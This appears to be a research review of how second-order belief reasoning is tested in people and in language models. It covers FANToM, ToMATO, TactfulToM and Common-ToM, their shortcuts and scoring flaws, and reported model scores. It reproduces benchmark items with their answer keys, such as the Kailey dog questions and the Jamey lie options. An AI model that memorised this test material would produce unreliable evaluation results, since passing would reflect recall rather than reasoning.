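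For their own experiment, they wrote four stories with plots that went seven levels deep. They filmed each story twice, once with actors playing the scenes and once with a narrator. The 66 participants, all students in Edinburgh, watched one version of each story. For each question they then saw two short films and chose the one that fitted the story. Participants chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and their accuracy did not reliably decline from one level to seven. Questions about mental states were no harder than questions about other nested relations, such as possession.

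O'Grady and colleagues concluded that people handle deep nesting easily, and compared it to vision, which is complicated to describe but takes no conscious effort. However, as the nesting of mental states deepened, participants became less confident and replayed most kinds of question more often. Replays did not increase for the acted scenes about mental states, which the researchers considered closest to everyday life.

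Wilson, Hruby and colleagues disputed that conclusion eight years later in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (2023), arguing that participants could often choose the right answer after following only part of the belief chain. They judged that more than half the questions in the Edinburgh study, and in a 2017 study by Oesch and Dunbar, had this weakness. For one nine-level question from the 2017 study, they worked out the answer for all 16 shorter chains that start at either end, and 14 gave the same answer as the whole chain.

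To prevent this, they wrote stories in which the characters' views differ more. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a little box and goes indoors. Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The adults then see the wind blow it under the family car, but Mary does not. Mum goes to answer the door. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, and Gran goes with her but on the way suggests Mum's study instead. Mary then meets Peter, and they leave it in the living room. Once she has gone, Peter moves it to his bedroom.

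The question was where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. Participants chose from seven places, each of which corresponds to following a different part of the chain:

| Part of the chain followed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | Study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | Kitchen |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Behind the bush |
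| The whole chain | Little box |
| Peter thinks | Bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | Living room |

The design still allows a few wrong methods to produce the right answer, because following the chain from Peter as far as Mum or Dad also leads to the little box.

In their first experiment, 66 people answered five-level questions about two of Oesch and Dunbar's stories and two of the new ones. They got 80% right on the older stories and 17% on the new ones, barely above the 14% expected from guessing. The text stayed on the screen, so they did not have to remember it. A second experiment used only the new stories. Thirty people without extra help got 15% right. Another 30 got 45% right after the researchers offered a £10 bonus, suggested using pen and paper, and built up the full question one believer at a time. The experiment cannot show which of these measures helped.

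The new stories had five characters instead of four, and one was much longer than the others. Length alone does not explain the low scores, because people did no better than chance on the story about the drawing, which was about as long as the older ones. The extra character may have made the task harder, besides making it harder to succeed by following only part of the chain.

The reply is convincing about the written tests. In one of the older stories, three people waiting for a job interview all find the fourth, Gavin, rude, so any part of the five-level chain leads to the same answer. As with common ground, the extra levels don't make the question harder. But Wilson and colleagues did not retest the Edinburgh films, so their results don't show whether people follow nested beliefs more easily when they watch events than when they read about them.

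In Wilson and colleagues' second experiment, most people got both stories right only at the first two levels, even with help. They did less well on two-level questions than the researchers expected from studies of five- and six-year-olds. The researchers attribute this to the number of characters, places and events the stories needed to support a five-level question. A question's difficulty can therefore depend on the story as well as the nesting depth.

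### What a fair test needs

A wrong answer to a second-order question is informative only if the respondent remembers the relevant events. Arslan and colleagues ensured this by repeating the story, while Wilson and colleagues left the text on the screen. The puppy story shows that a first-order question about the same event is also necessary, because a respondent who is mistaken about the inner believer can still answer the second-order question correctly by accident.

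The answer must also differ from what a respondent would say after considering only one person. The table compares the correct answers in four cases with the answers that simpler methods would give.

| Question | Correct answer | Inner believer's own belief | Outer believer's own belief | First location or gift mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream van | Park | Church | Church | Park |
| Chocolate bar | Drawer | Toy chest | Toy chest | Drawer |
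| Birthday puppy | Toy | Puppy | Puppy | Puppy |
| Where Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is | Kitchen | Study | Kitchen | Little box |

A respondent who gives the inner-belief answer gets all four questions wrong. One who ignores Gran still gets the last question right, because Dad himself believes the drawing is in the kitchen. None of the shortcuts in the table works on the puppy story, but a respondent could still pass by repeating what the mother told Peter.

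Asking children to explain their answers can help reveal such shortcuts, although the result depends on how researchers score the explanations. In Arslan and colleagues' older group, 41 of 48 children got the puppy question right, but only 14 gave an explanation that the researchers accepted. On the chocolate bar question, 33 answered correctly and 26 gave an accepted explanation. Some children may have used a shortcut to reach "a toy", the correct answer to the puppy question. But Arslan and colleagues had no category for explanations that mentioned the surprise, which Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan had accepted.

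The five-level questions in Wilson and colleagues' first experiment have a different weakness. In both new stories, the correct answer is the object's first location. So few people answered correctly that they evidently did not rely on this pattern, but a test for language models would need to rule out that the models do.

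## Scripted group conversations in which someone misses a part

FANToM (Kim et al., 2023) is a test that uses small talk instead of stories about hidden objects. Someone leaves a group conversation, misses part of it and comes back, and the questions are about what that person knows.

### From a coffee break to a set of questions

Kim and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early language model from OpenAI, write 256 conversations between people who have just met. Each conversation has a topic, such as pets, and moves through subtopics such as breeds and favourite foods. Two or three people start talking, and up to five can be present at once. As the subtopic changes, a script picks people at random to leave or join. Those who leave give one of 64 ready-made reasons, such as an expiring parking meter. When someone joins, the instructions tell the model not to repeat earlier details.

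In the paper's main example, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting coffee. For such episodes, GPT-4 listed what the others had said in the person's absence and not mentioned again, then wrote three factual questions about it, such as "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" Each question has a full answer, which uses the part Kailey missed (here, "a golden retriever"), and a limited answer, which uses only what she heard. In this case, she heard nothing about the breed.

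Each factual question then becomes six questions about who knows what:

| Question | Format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free answer | She does not know |
| The same question | Choice of two options | "Kailey does not know the breed" |
| Who could correctly answer the question about the breed? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
| Could David answer it? (repeated for each person) | Yes or no | Yes for everyone but Kailey |
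| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does Sally know this? (repeated for each person) | Yes or no | Yes for everyone but Kailey |

The wrong option in the second row is that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever. Wrong options are written to share more words with the conversation than correct ones, so a model that copies the most relevant passage will fail. The belief question also has a second-order version, which asks what David thinks about Kailey's belief.

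The limited answer is sometimes a false belief rather than "does not know". In another published example, Anna says she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina arrives afterwards and hears Anna say that she likes energetic songs. According to the answer key, Gina falsely believes that Anna motivated herself with music. But Gina could just as well have no view on how Anna motivated herself.

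Three crowd workers checked each conversation for coherence. Workers also checked the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and Kim and colleagues removed the question sets that workers marked as wrong, roughly 8.6% of the total. About 10,000 questions remained.

### When every answer has to be right

All six questions depend on who heard the information. Kim and colleagues therefore added a strict score that counts a set as passed only if the model answers every question in it correctly. The main version of this score leaves out the free-form answers so that it can be compared with human results.

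For the human baseline, 11 graduate students in computer science answered 32 sets between them and passed 87.5%. GPT-4, the best model not trained on the task, passed 12.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting, which here meant adding "let's think step by step", raised this to 26.6%. Those scores are for short extracts around the absence. Given the whole conversation, GPT-4 passed 4.5%, or 15.4% with chain-of-thought.

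GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the format. It answered 73.3% of the multiple-choice belief questions correctly, but it was right only 37.8% of the time when asked to list who could answer the factual question, and 36.4% when asked to list who knew the information. Working out what Kailey believes about the dog should require working out who heard about it. Kim and colleagues called such partial success "illusory" theory of mind, and Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, concluded that no existing model showed coherent theory of mind.

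The formats are not equally hard, however. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, whereas a list question about four people has 16 possible answers. The strict score also requires more correct answers from models than from people. The students answered one belief question and two list questions per set, because Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for them. Models also had to answer those, for nearly four people on average, which makes about eleven answers per set. If its errors were independent, a model that got 96.5% of its answers right would pass only about 68% of the sets.

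The students' percentages correspond to two wrong answers on the belief questions and three on each kind of list. All eight errors were in four of the 32 sets, so they were not independent. This could happen if a student misunderstood a conversation and answered its questions consistently with that misunderstanding, or if a few sets were faulty.

Kim and colleagues checked whether a model's answers about the same person agreed across the four questions on who knew what. GPT-4's answers agreed in 66.8% of cases and ChatGPT's in 51.6%. The type of error depended on the question format. When asked to list who knew the information, models more often included people who had missed it than left out people who had heard it. When asked about one person at a time, they were more likely than in lists to say that someone who had heard it did not know. Chain-of-thought mostly reduced the error of treating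 people who had missed the information as knowing it, but in lists it also made most models leave out more people who did know.

Training on FANToM did not remove the inconsistency. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model, learned to answer 93.4% of the multiple-choice belief questions about unfamiliar topics correctly, close to the students' 93.8%. Yet it passed only 53.7% of sets.

A model could also do well on the belief questions by always saying that people don't know. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues' released code includes a control task in which nobody has missed anything. One version of GPT-3.5 got 10.1% of the multiple-choice belief questions right in the main task and 96.0% in the control, so it must have attributed the full information to almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus was more balanced, with 79.2% in the main task and 71.3% in the control. But the control can't show whether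 a model has considered the outer believer, because when everyone has heard everything, David, Kailey and the reader all believe the same thing.

### Second-order questions were not harder

In 2023 most models did better on second-order belief questions than on first-order ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's models. The June and October rows show two runs of the same GPT-4 version. Cyclic questions involve only two people, and acyclic ones involve a third.

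| Model | First-order | Second-order | Cyclic | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 15.4 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 15.6 |
| InstructGPT, chain-of-thought | 23.9 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 17.3 |
| ChatGPT | 21.2 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ChatGPT, chain-of-thought | 47.8 | 42.6 | 44.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4 (June) | 63.8 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4 (June), chain-of-thought | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4 (October) | 49.1 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
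| GPT-4 (October), chain-of-thought | 45.8 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 65.4 |

Kim and colleagues also tested three open models. Mistral, Falcon and Llama 2 all did better on second-order questions, with and without chain-of-thought. The only exceptions to the pattern were InstructGPT and ChatGPT with chain-of-thought. Kim and colleagues note that ToMi, an earlier set of short stories, produced a similar result.

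Acyclic questions were somewhat harder than cyclic ones for most models. Chain-of-thought usually helped more with acyclic questions, which Kim and colleagues took as a sign that it helps models keep track of several people. The results for ChatGPT and the June run of GPT-4 do not fit that explanation. Chain-of-thought raised ChatGPT's score by 13.7 points on cyclic questions and 9.5 on acyclic ones, and it slightly lowered GPT-4's acyclic score.

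Small differences in this table mean little because of how the answers were scored. The first- and second-order scores appear to come from the free answers, since for nearly every model they average out to its free-answer score. A program converted each free answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted it as correct if it was closer to the right reference answer than to the wrong one. Kim and colleagues warn that nonsense can pass this check. Falcon with chain-of-thought scored 76.3% on second-order questions, higher than any run of GPT-4, but its answers counted as correct shared far less wording with the reference answers than GPT-4's did.

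### What David knows about Kailey's absence

The conversations may explain why the extra layer did not make the questions harder. David sees Kailey leave for coffee and come back, so he knows she missed what Linda said about the dog. He correctly thinks that Kailey does not know the breed, so the answer to what Kailey believes is also the answer to what David thinks she believes.

The question can therefore show when a model ignores Kailey, because David knows that the dog is a golden retriever, but not when it ignores David.

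This explanation is an inference that Kim and colleagues did not test, but it fits how they made the questions. The correct option comes from the limited answer, which depends on what the absent person heard. The published procedure has no separate step for working out what the outer believer knows about that person.

In a second-order question reprinted by Lei and colleagues, Gabriela tells Mia that she loves grilling, especially salmon, and Emily joins them later. The question is what Gabriela believes Emily thinks about Gabriela's favourite cooking method and dish. The wrong option is that Gabriela believes Emily thinks they are grilling and grilled salmon. The correct option is only that Emily is unaware of them. Because it doesn't mention Gabriela's beliefs, it would answer the first-order question equally well.

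As in the visit example, this would be a real test of second-order belief if Kailey learned something privately, for instance if Linda texted her a photo of the dog without David finding out. The published instructions for generating the conversations include people leaving and joining, but no private messages.

The inference explains why second-order questions were no harder, but not why models often did better on them. Perhaps naming a second person highlights that people know different things, or the scoring method favours the longer answers. You et al. checked three other tests for questions that need less nested reasoning than their wording suggests, but they did not check FANToM.

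Newer models show a similar pattern. In 2026, Lei and colleagues tested four of them on 181 first-order and 143 second-order questions from FANToM, each with two answer options. They also tested them on Hi-ToM, a set of stories about moved objects in which characters may lie or speak privately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, the baseline for their own method.

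| Model | FANToM, first-order | FANToM, second-order | Hi-ToM, first-order | Hi-ToM, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.5 | 85.3 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.5 | 75.5 | 93.8 | 65.0 |

Of the four models, only GPT-5.4 did worse on FANToM's second-order questions than on its first-order ones, by about three questions. On Hi-ToM, all four did worse on second-order questions, by 6 to 29 points. We would expect this difference between the tests if FANToM's second-order questions don't require second-order reasoning, but it could also arise because Hi-ToM has 15 answer options and different kinds of events.

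### The 2026 rerun

In June 2026 Lukas Frei reran part of FANToM on newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4% of the sets on the strict score, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed more than 60%. These scores are much higher than GPT-4's 12.3% in 2023, but still below the students' 87.5%.

The sample contained 174 of the 870 available sets, chosen to preserve the original mix of conversation lengths and question types. Frei replaced the original scoring program with a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, because the old method could misjudge answers. Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from this change in scoring. The sample also included sets in which nobody had missed the information. These are much easier, at least for older models. In the results Kim and colleagues released, GPT-4o passed 45.5% of them but 2.0% of the others.

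The human baseline is also uncertain, because with only 32 sets the students' true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also answered far fewer questions per set than the models did, so GPT-5.5's lower score does not show that it understands any single question less well than they do.

Results still differed by format, with the new models doing much better when choosing between two statements about a person's belief than when listing everyone who knew something. Frei gives no separate score for second-order questions, so the rerun cannot show whether those questions have become easier or harder relative to first-order ones.

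Other results from 2026 also depend heavily on how many answers must be right together. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,805 two-option questions from FANToM one at a time. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 77.6% right, more than GPT-5.6 Luna's 72.2%. In results released by Kim and colleagues, the same version of GPT-3.5 had passed just 0.2% of the sets in which someone missed information.

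*ABACUS* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a model must correctly answer two questions about the same participant. In the knowledge pairs, the participant knows the information in one case but not the other, so a model that gives the same answer twice always fails. At maximum reasoning effort, Kimi K3 got about half of the knowledge pairs and 70% of the belief pairs right. It got all six answers right 35% of the time.

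A model that is told who was present can still get belief questions wrong. *CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that labels each remark with the people who heard it. The method scored 28.0% on FANToM under the test's own scoring rules.

### Assuming too much, or too little

One of the two common kinds of error Frei describes is ignoring someone's absence. In one conversation, Josue explains how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins the conversation only after this, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that he knew about it because Josue had told the group. Using their own method, Lei and colleagues found that a model sometimes made a similar error, treating a person who heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

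The other mistake is to require explicit confirmation that someone knows something. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are talking about support networks when Tatianna joins and describes using her own difficulties to help others. Jada praises her for turning a challenge into an opportunity, and Cash hears this. GPT-5.5 still didn't count Cash's beliefs as changed without a clearer statement. This makes models leave people out of lists, and one missing name fails a set.

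The first error credits people with knowledge they don't have, and the second denies them knowledge they do have. Making a model more cautious may replace one error with the other, as chain-of-thought did for most models' lists in 2023. Caution is sometimes reasonable, because someone who is present when something is said may not hear or remember it, though FANToM's answer key assumes they do.

### Collin, Nina and Elena

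One item in the rerun has a disputed answer. Collin tells Elena about his family's New Year's Eve tradition, and she leaves. Later Nina joins and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition.

According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about it, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes Nina does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Frei considers the model's answer defensible and thinks the test question is at fault.

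The question is ambiguous. Collin presumably believes the woman in front of him knows about the tradition, because he thinks she is Elena. If someone asked him about Nina by name, he might say she had never heard of it, or he might not know who she was.

The mistake may have come from how the conversations were generated. The published instructions to the model describe anyone who joins as returning after leaving. If Nina had not been there before, her "I'm back" would have made no sense, and the model may have continued as though Elena had returned.

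A reader commenting on the rerun argued that some apparent failures may occur because the model's answer and the answer key are based on different assumptions about the participants. Frei agreed and suggested that such tests may need to examine a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

The item matters for second-order questions because Collin, unlike David, seems to be wrong about what the other person knows. Nina is unaware of the tradition, and Collin seems to think she knows about it, but the answer key says he thinks she is unaware. The model that accounted for his mistake therefore failed, though it would have passed by ignoring Collin and reporting only what Nina knows.

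## Dialogues generated with hidden thoughts or white lies

The people in FANToM's conversations know different things because some of them leave and miss part of the talk. But people who hear every word can also misread each other, since they can't hear each other's thoughts. For *ToMATO*, a test published in 2025, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues had language models role-play conversations and write down their characters' private thoughts. In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob both stay in the room, but Bob thinks Alice feels relieved when she feels frustrated.

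### Thoughts as an answer key

Both characters in a conversation are played by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each has a goal and a personality that the other cannot see. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before each remark, the model playing the first character completes a thought that begins "I think". The model playing the second character completes one that begins "I think that he/she thinks".
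2. The model then writes what its character says aloud.
3. A program deletes the thought, so the other model receives only the spoken words.
4. The conversation ends after seven turns each.
5. Each thought becomes the correct answer to a question about what the character was thinking when making that remark. The three wrong options are other thoughts that the same character had during the conversation.

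Other conversations use different openings to cover intentions ("I will"), desires ("I want"), emotions ("I feel") and knowledge ("I know"). Bob's thought about Alice's frustration or relief is a belief about an emotion, so only the "thinks that he/she thinks" questions are strictly second-order belief questions.

Shinoda and colleagues generated 800 conversations and kept the 753 that crowd workers found coherent and harmless. Workers and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini also checked the answer options, which left about 5,400 questions.

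Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests often differ in style from the right ones. ToMATO avoids this flaw by taking its wrong options from real thoughts. Only 1.16% of the distinct words in its options were statistically linked to an option being right or wrong, compared with 4.49% in FANToM.

### When the outer believer is wrong

To find false beliefs, the researchers compared the two characters' thoughts at each turn. Three annotators and GPT-4o mini judged whether the second character had understood the first. A question entered the false-belief subset only if GPT-4o mini and most of the annotators found at least a partial misunderstanding. The subset has 806 questions across the five kinds of mental state.

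The table gives the percentage of belief questions answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%. The word-matching program picks the option that shares the most words with the question.

| Respondent | First-order | Second-order | False-belief subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.2 | 68.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.7 | 49.9 | 43.1 |
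| Word matching | 40.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| People | 87.5 | 87.5 | 84.4 |

All nine models in the study did worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones, whereas most models in FANToM did better on second-order questions. All nine did even worse on the false-belief subset of the second-order questions. The second-order score includes this subset, so the gap between the false-belief questions and the other second-order questions must be larger than the table shows.

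The subset matters because the outer believer is wrong about the inner one, unlike David in the FANToM example. A model that ignores Bob and works out what Alice really has in mind should therefore answer incorrectly. We would expect the lower scores if models sometimes do this.

They don't prove it, however, because the inner-belief answer is not among the options. All four options are things the outer believer thought about the inner one. A model that ignored the outer believer would have to pick the option closest to the inner believer's real thought, and that could be the correct option if the misunderstanding was only partial.

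The human scores come from 32 questions per column, so the difference between 87.5% and 84.4% is one question. With so few questions, people's true accuracy on the false-belief questions could plausibly be from about 68% to 93%. The models' scores are below that range.

The effect of a false belief also depends on what the belief is about. For intentions, GPT-4o mini scored 64.9% on all second-order questions but 47.4% on the false-belief subset. For emotions, it scored about 72% on both the full set and the subset, where people scored 71.9%.

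### How far to trust the stated thoughts

The answer key records what a model wrote when told to begin with "I think that he/she thinks". Because the dialogue is fiction, that text determines what the character thought, but the spoken words may not give a reader enough evidence to infer it. The checks should have removed the worst cases, but some may remain among the questions that people got wrong.

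The researchers also generated conversations in which each model could see the other's thoughts, goal and personality. Annotators still found misunderstandings in 30.5% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 39.0%, compared with 51.0% and 46.6% when everything was hidden. Since a character who can see the other's thoughts has little reason to get them wrong, some of the supposed false beliefs may be lapses by the role-playing model or overly strict judgements. Requiring human and model judges to agree should have kept many of these out of the final subset.

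The wrong options come from other moments in the same conversation, so a respondent may also be able to pick the right answer just by matching a thought to a remark by topic. The model wrote each thought together with the remark that followed, so the two are likely to be about the same thing. If Bob has just mentioned the price, the option about the price is a good guess, whatever he thinks Alice believes. The word-matching program scored 38% on second-order questions, which suggests that such links help a little. A language model could match by meaning as well as by wording.

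Two of the models in the table may have had an advantage. Shinoda and colleagues warn that it is unfair to compare Llama models with others, because a Llama model wrote the conversations. GPT-4o mini helped check the questions, and this check may have removed some it would have got wrong.

### Scores for newer models

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine more recent models to see whether reasoning at length before answering helps. These are some of their results for ToMATO's belief questions:

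| Model | Reasons at length | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.4 | 76.7 |
| o3 | Yes | 86.6 | 73.7 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 85.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 78.9 | 67.0 |

All nine models scored 8 to 23 percentage points lower on second-order questions than on first-order ones. Across ToMATO as a whole, every reasoning model scored lower than the model from the same family that answered without extended reasoning. Changing how long o3 reasoned had a negligible effect. But Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) wherever they could, which may have cut some reasoning short.

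In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported scores on 1,396 ToMATO questions of all kinds. GPT-5.6 Luna got 81.9% right, GPT-4o mini 75.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 66.8%. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 81.6%, which is hard to believe because GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 55.8% on the whole test in the original study, while GPT-4o mini's scores in the two studies differ by less than two points. This also casts doubt on the surprisingly high FANToM score that Chung and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5.

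Neither study gives separate results for the false-belief subset, where ignoring the outer believer should lead to a wrong answer. The original paper's scores, which cover models released in 2024 or earlier, are therefore still the best evidence on those questions.

### Beliefs that change during the conversation

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) used the same hidden-thought method but planned in advance when a character would change their mind. In one conversation, Alex assumes that Bella's Bistro takes same-day bookings, then learns from Ben, the manager, that it requires 24 hours' notice. The test, DToM-Track, has 5,794 questions, 768 of them second-order. Language models checked the questions, and there is no human baseline.

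The six models averaged 50.1% on first-order questions about a particular turn and 47.2% on second-order questions, which ask what one character thought another believed at a particular turn. This gap was much smaller than the one in ToMATO. GPT-4o mini scored almost the same on both types, while Ministral-14B, a smaller model from Mistral, fell from 54.4% on first-order questions to 43.4% on second-order ones.

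When a character's belief changed, the models averaged 63.9% on questions about the new belief but only 27.7% on questions about the earlier one, barely better than guessing.

This could matter for second-order questions because an outer believer often has outdated information. In the visit example, David thinks Kailey still holds a belief she has given up. A model that loses track of old beliefs might answer "Monday" even if it can handle the nesting. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this connection.

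Their average of 44.7% on "false belief" questions covers more than second-order false beliefs. One of their templates is a first-order question about what a character actually believed, despite the other's assumption, so the correct answer is the inner believer's own belief. In another, the question is what someone "incorrectly assumed" about the other character, and this wording reveals that the outer believer is wrong.

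### A lie to spare someone's feelings

Someone who tells a white lie deliberately creates a difference between what people believe. For TactfulToM, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 outlines by hand, each containing a lie, the real reason for telling it, and usually the truth. GPT-4o turned these into conversations one part at a time, because it had trouble recognising white lies and might have misunderstood an instruction to write one.

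Unlike in ToMATO, some characters leave the room. In the published dialogue, four friends are planning a cooking night. While Pearl and Donyae are away, Jamey tells Marithza that he prefers casual restaurants to upscale ones. Donyae comes back briefly and leaves again. Pearl then returns and suggests trying a new Italian restaurant at the weekend, and Jamey says he has to work.

Jamey is the liar, Pearl is the target, and Donyae is the observer. Marithza, the accomplice, has heard Jamey's real reason. The observer usually learns the truth, but in this dialogue nobody says whether Jamey really has to work, so a reader must infer the lie from his taste in restaurants. Other dialogues are easier because they include a fact that contradicts the lie.

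One type of question asks what made it possible for the liar to tell the lie. The wrong options change one layer of belief or both. Applied to Jamey and Pearl, they would be roughly as follows:

| Option | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Jamey believes Pearl is unaware that he prefers casual restaurants | Nothing |
| Jamey believes Pearl thinks he prefers casual restaurants | Pearl's belief |
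| Jamey is unaware that Pearl is unaware of his preference | Jamey's belief about Pearl |
| Jamey is unaware that Pearl thinks he prefers casual restaurants | Both |

A model that considers only Pearl's belief can still eliminate two options, and guessing between the other two would be right half the time. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o scored between 47% and 63% on such questions, depending on how clearly the dialogue revealed the truth. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 59% and 66%, and people scored 87.2%. GPT-4o's scores are close to the 50% expected from such guessing, though other mistakes could lead to similar scores.

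The test also asks directly about second-order beliefs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with chain-of-thought prompting.

| What the dialogue reveals | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that contradicts the lie | 69.0 | 62.6 |
| A fact that doesn't settle whether it is a lie | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| Neither | 71.5 | 55.6 |

Twelve people answered questions about 15 of the conversations and got 88.2% of the belief questions right. That figure combines first- and second-order questions.

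In the published template, second-order questions are about what the liar thinks the target believes. Jamey correctly thinks that Pearl doesn't know his real reason, so a model can ignore his beliefs and report that she doesn't know. A question about what Pearl thinks Jamey believes would be a better test, because she wrongly thinks he believes he has to work. Any successful white lie creates a second-order false belief like this one, but Liu and colleagues don't report a separate score for questions about it.

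Models did much worse when they had to list everyone who could tell whether the liar's statement was true. People got 90.7% of these lists right. With chain-of-thought prompting, DeepSeek-V3 got between 19% and 39% right and GPT-4o got no more than 9%. GPT-4o did better when it answered directly, in all five categories of white lie. As in FANToM, scores on lists are not directly comparable with those on multiple-choice questions.

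### Nested beliefs in groups of four

Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, used nested beliefs to help explain people's behaviour. Their test, SocialMindChange, follows groups of four people through five connected scenes. A language model first planned what each person would believe, feel, intend and do. The plan also included second- and third-order states, such as what A believes B believes about C's intentions, where they helped explain a reaction. A model then wrote dialogue to match the plan.

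The multiple-choice questions ask what one member of the group should say to help another, how everyone will react, and why. In one story, Kevin has failed a maths quiz and Maya is impatient with him. Angela points out that his first step was correct and asks Maya to criticise the rule he applied rather than Kevin himself. One question asks why Kevin then feels calmer. One possible explanation is that he has changed his mind about what Maya thinks of him.

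However, a respondent doesn't always have to infer the nested states. For example, they can read in the background to Kevin's story that he "believes classmates see him as hopeless".

Five graduate students averaged 76.6%, compared with 48.9% for GPT-4o, the best of the nine models tested. GPT-4o's score fell to 45.3% with five people in the group and 37.5% with six. Each extra person adds both first-order states and possible nested ones to follow, so either could explain the decline. Liang and Nakamura do not report scores by order, and they tested only older models.

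## Recorded human talk and live negotiation between models

Soubki and colleagues built Common-ToM, a test published in 2024, by inferring what each speaker in recorded telephone calls thought the other believed. Researchers can only infer such beliefs from what real speakers say, whereas the writer of a fictional dialogue can decide what the characters believe.

### Four telephone calls

The calls come from CALLHOME, a collection of 120 unscripted conversations between close friends or relatives. Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, annotated four of them, which contain 1,710 turns. They broke each turn into propositions, such as "B is now not smoking", and gave each speaker two labels for every proposition:

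- **Belief.** The speaker thinks the proposition is certainly true, possibly true or certainly not true, or expresses no belief.
- **Common ground.** The speaker has just added the proposition to what they think both people believe, already had it there, or knows that one of them has rejected it.

The two speakers' common-ground labels can differ.

Annotators had to read ahead because a reply can reveal what the speaker already believed. In one call, A asks, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?" and B replies, "No. Not really." B knew this when A asked, but A and the reader learn it only from the reply. An ordinary question can therefore create a brief information asymmetry without anyone leaving or whispering. The four annotators agreed reasonably well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

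Soubki and colleagues used the labels to generate yes-or-no questions about the moment a proposition first comes up and each moment a label changes. Each moment can produce 18 questions, one for each combination of three orders of belief, two starting speakers and three degrees of certainty. Both speakers accepted most propositions at once, so the researchers kept only a tenth of those, which left 7,374 questions.

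Fixed rules determine the answers. The answer to a first-order question is "yes" if the speaker's belief label matches the question, and a person who is certain of something also counts as thinking it possible. The answer to "Does A believe that B believes it is true?" is "yes" if A takes the proposition to be common ground and B's belief label matches. With "certainly not true" in place of "true", the answer is "yes" if A knows that the proposition has been rejected and B is certain that it is false. Otherwise the answer is "no".

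### Before and after turn 117

In the paper's main example, A asks at turn 116, "And now are you not smoking?" B answers at turn 117, "No. I am smoking." The proposition is that B is *not* smoking, so anyone who thinks it is certainly not true believes that B smokes. For simplicity, the table words the questions in terms of whether B smokes. Soubki and colleagues give the answers to the first and third questions, and the other two answers follow from the labels and the written rules.

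| Question | At turn 116 | At turn 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Does A believe that B smokes? | No | Yes |
| Does B believe that B smokes? | Yes | Yes |
| Does B believe that A believes it? | No | Yes |
| Does A believe that B believes it? | No | Yes |

A respondent can ignore B and still get the third question right at both turns, because B is right about what A believes. The fourth question is a better test at turn 116, where B knows about the smoking but A does not, so the inner-belief answer, "yes", is wrong.

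Few questions work this way. The two speakers have the same belief label in 84% of the questions. Applying the rules to the published label counts shows that a respondent who always gave the inner-belief answer would get about 95% of the second-order questions right.

The rules also miss cases where one speaker wrongly thinks the other believes something. In one labelled case, A is certain of a proposition and takes it to be common ground, but B has rejected it. A presumably thinks that B believes it, but under a literal reading of the rules, the answer to whether A thinks so is "no", because B's own label has to match as well. Common-ToM can therefore catch a respondent who assumes that the outer believer knows what the inner believer thinks, but "yes" is never the correct answer when the outer believer wrongly attributes a belief to the inner one.

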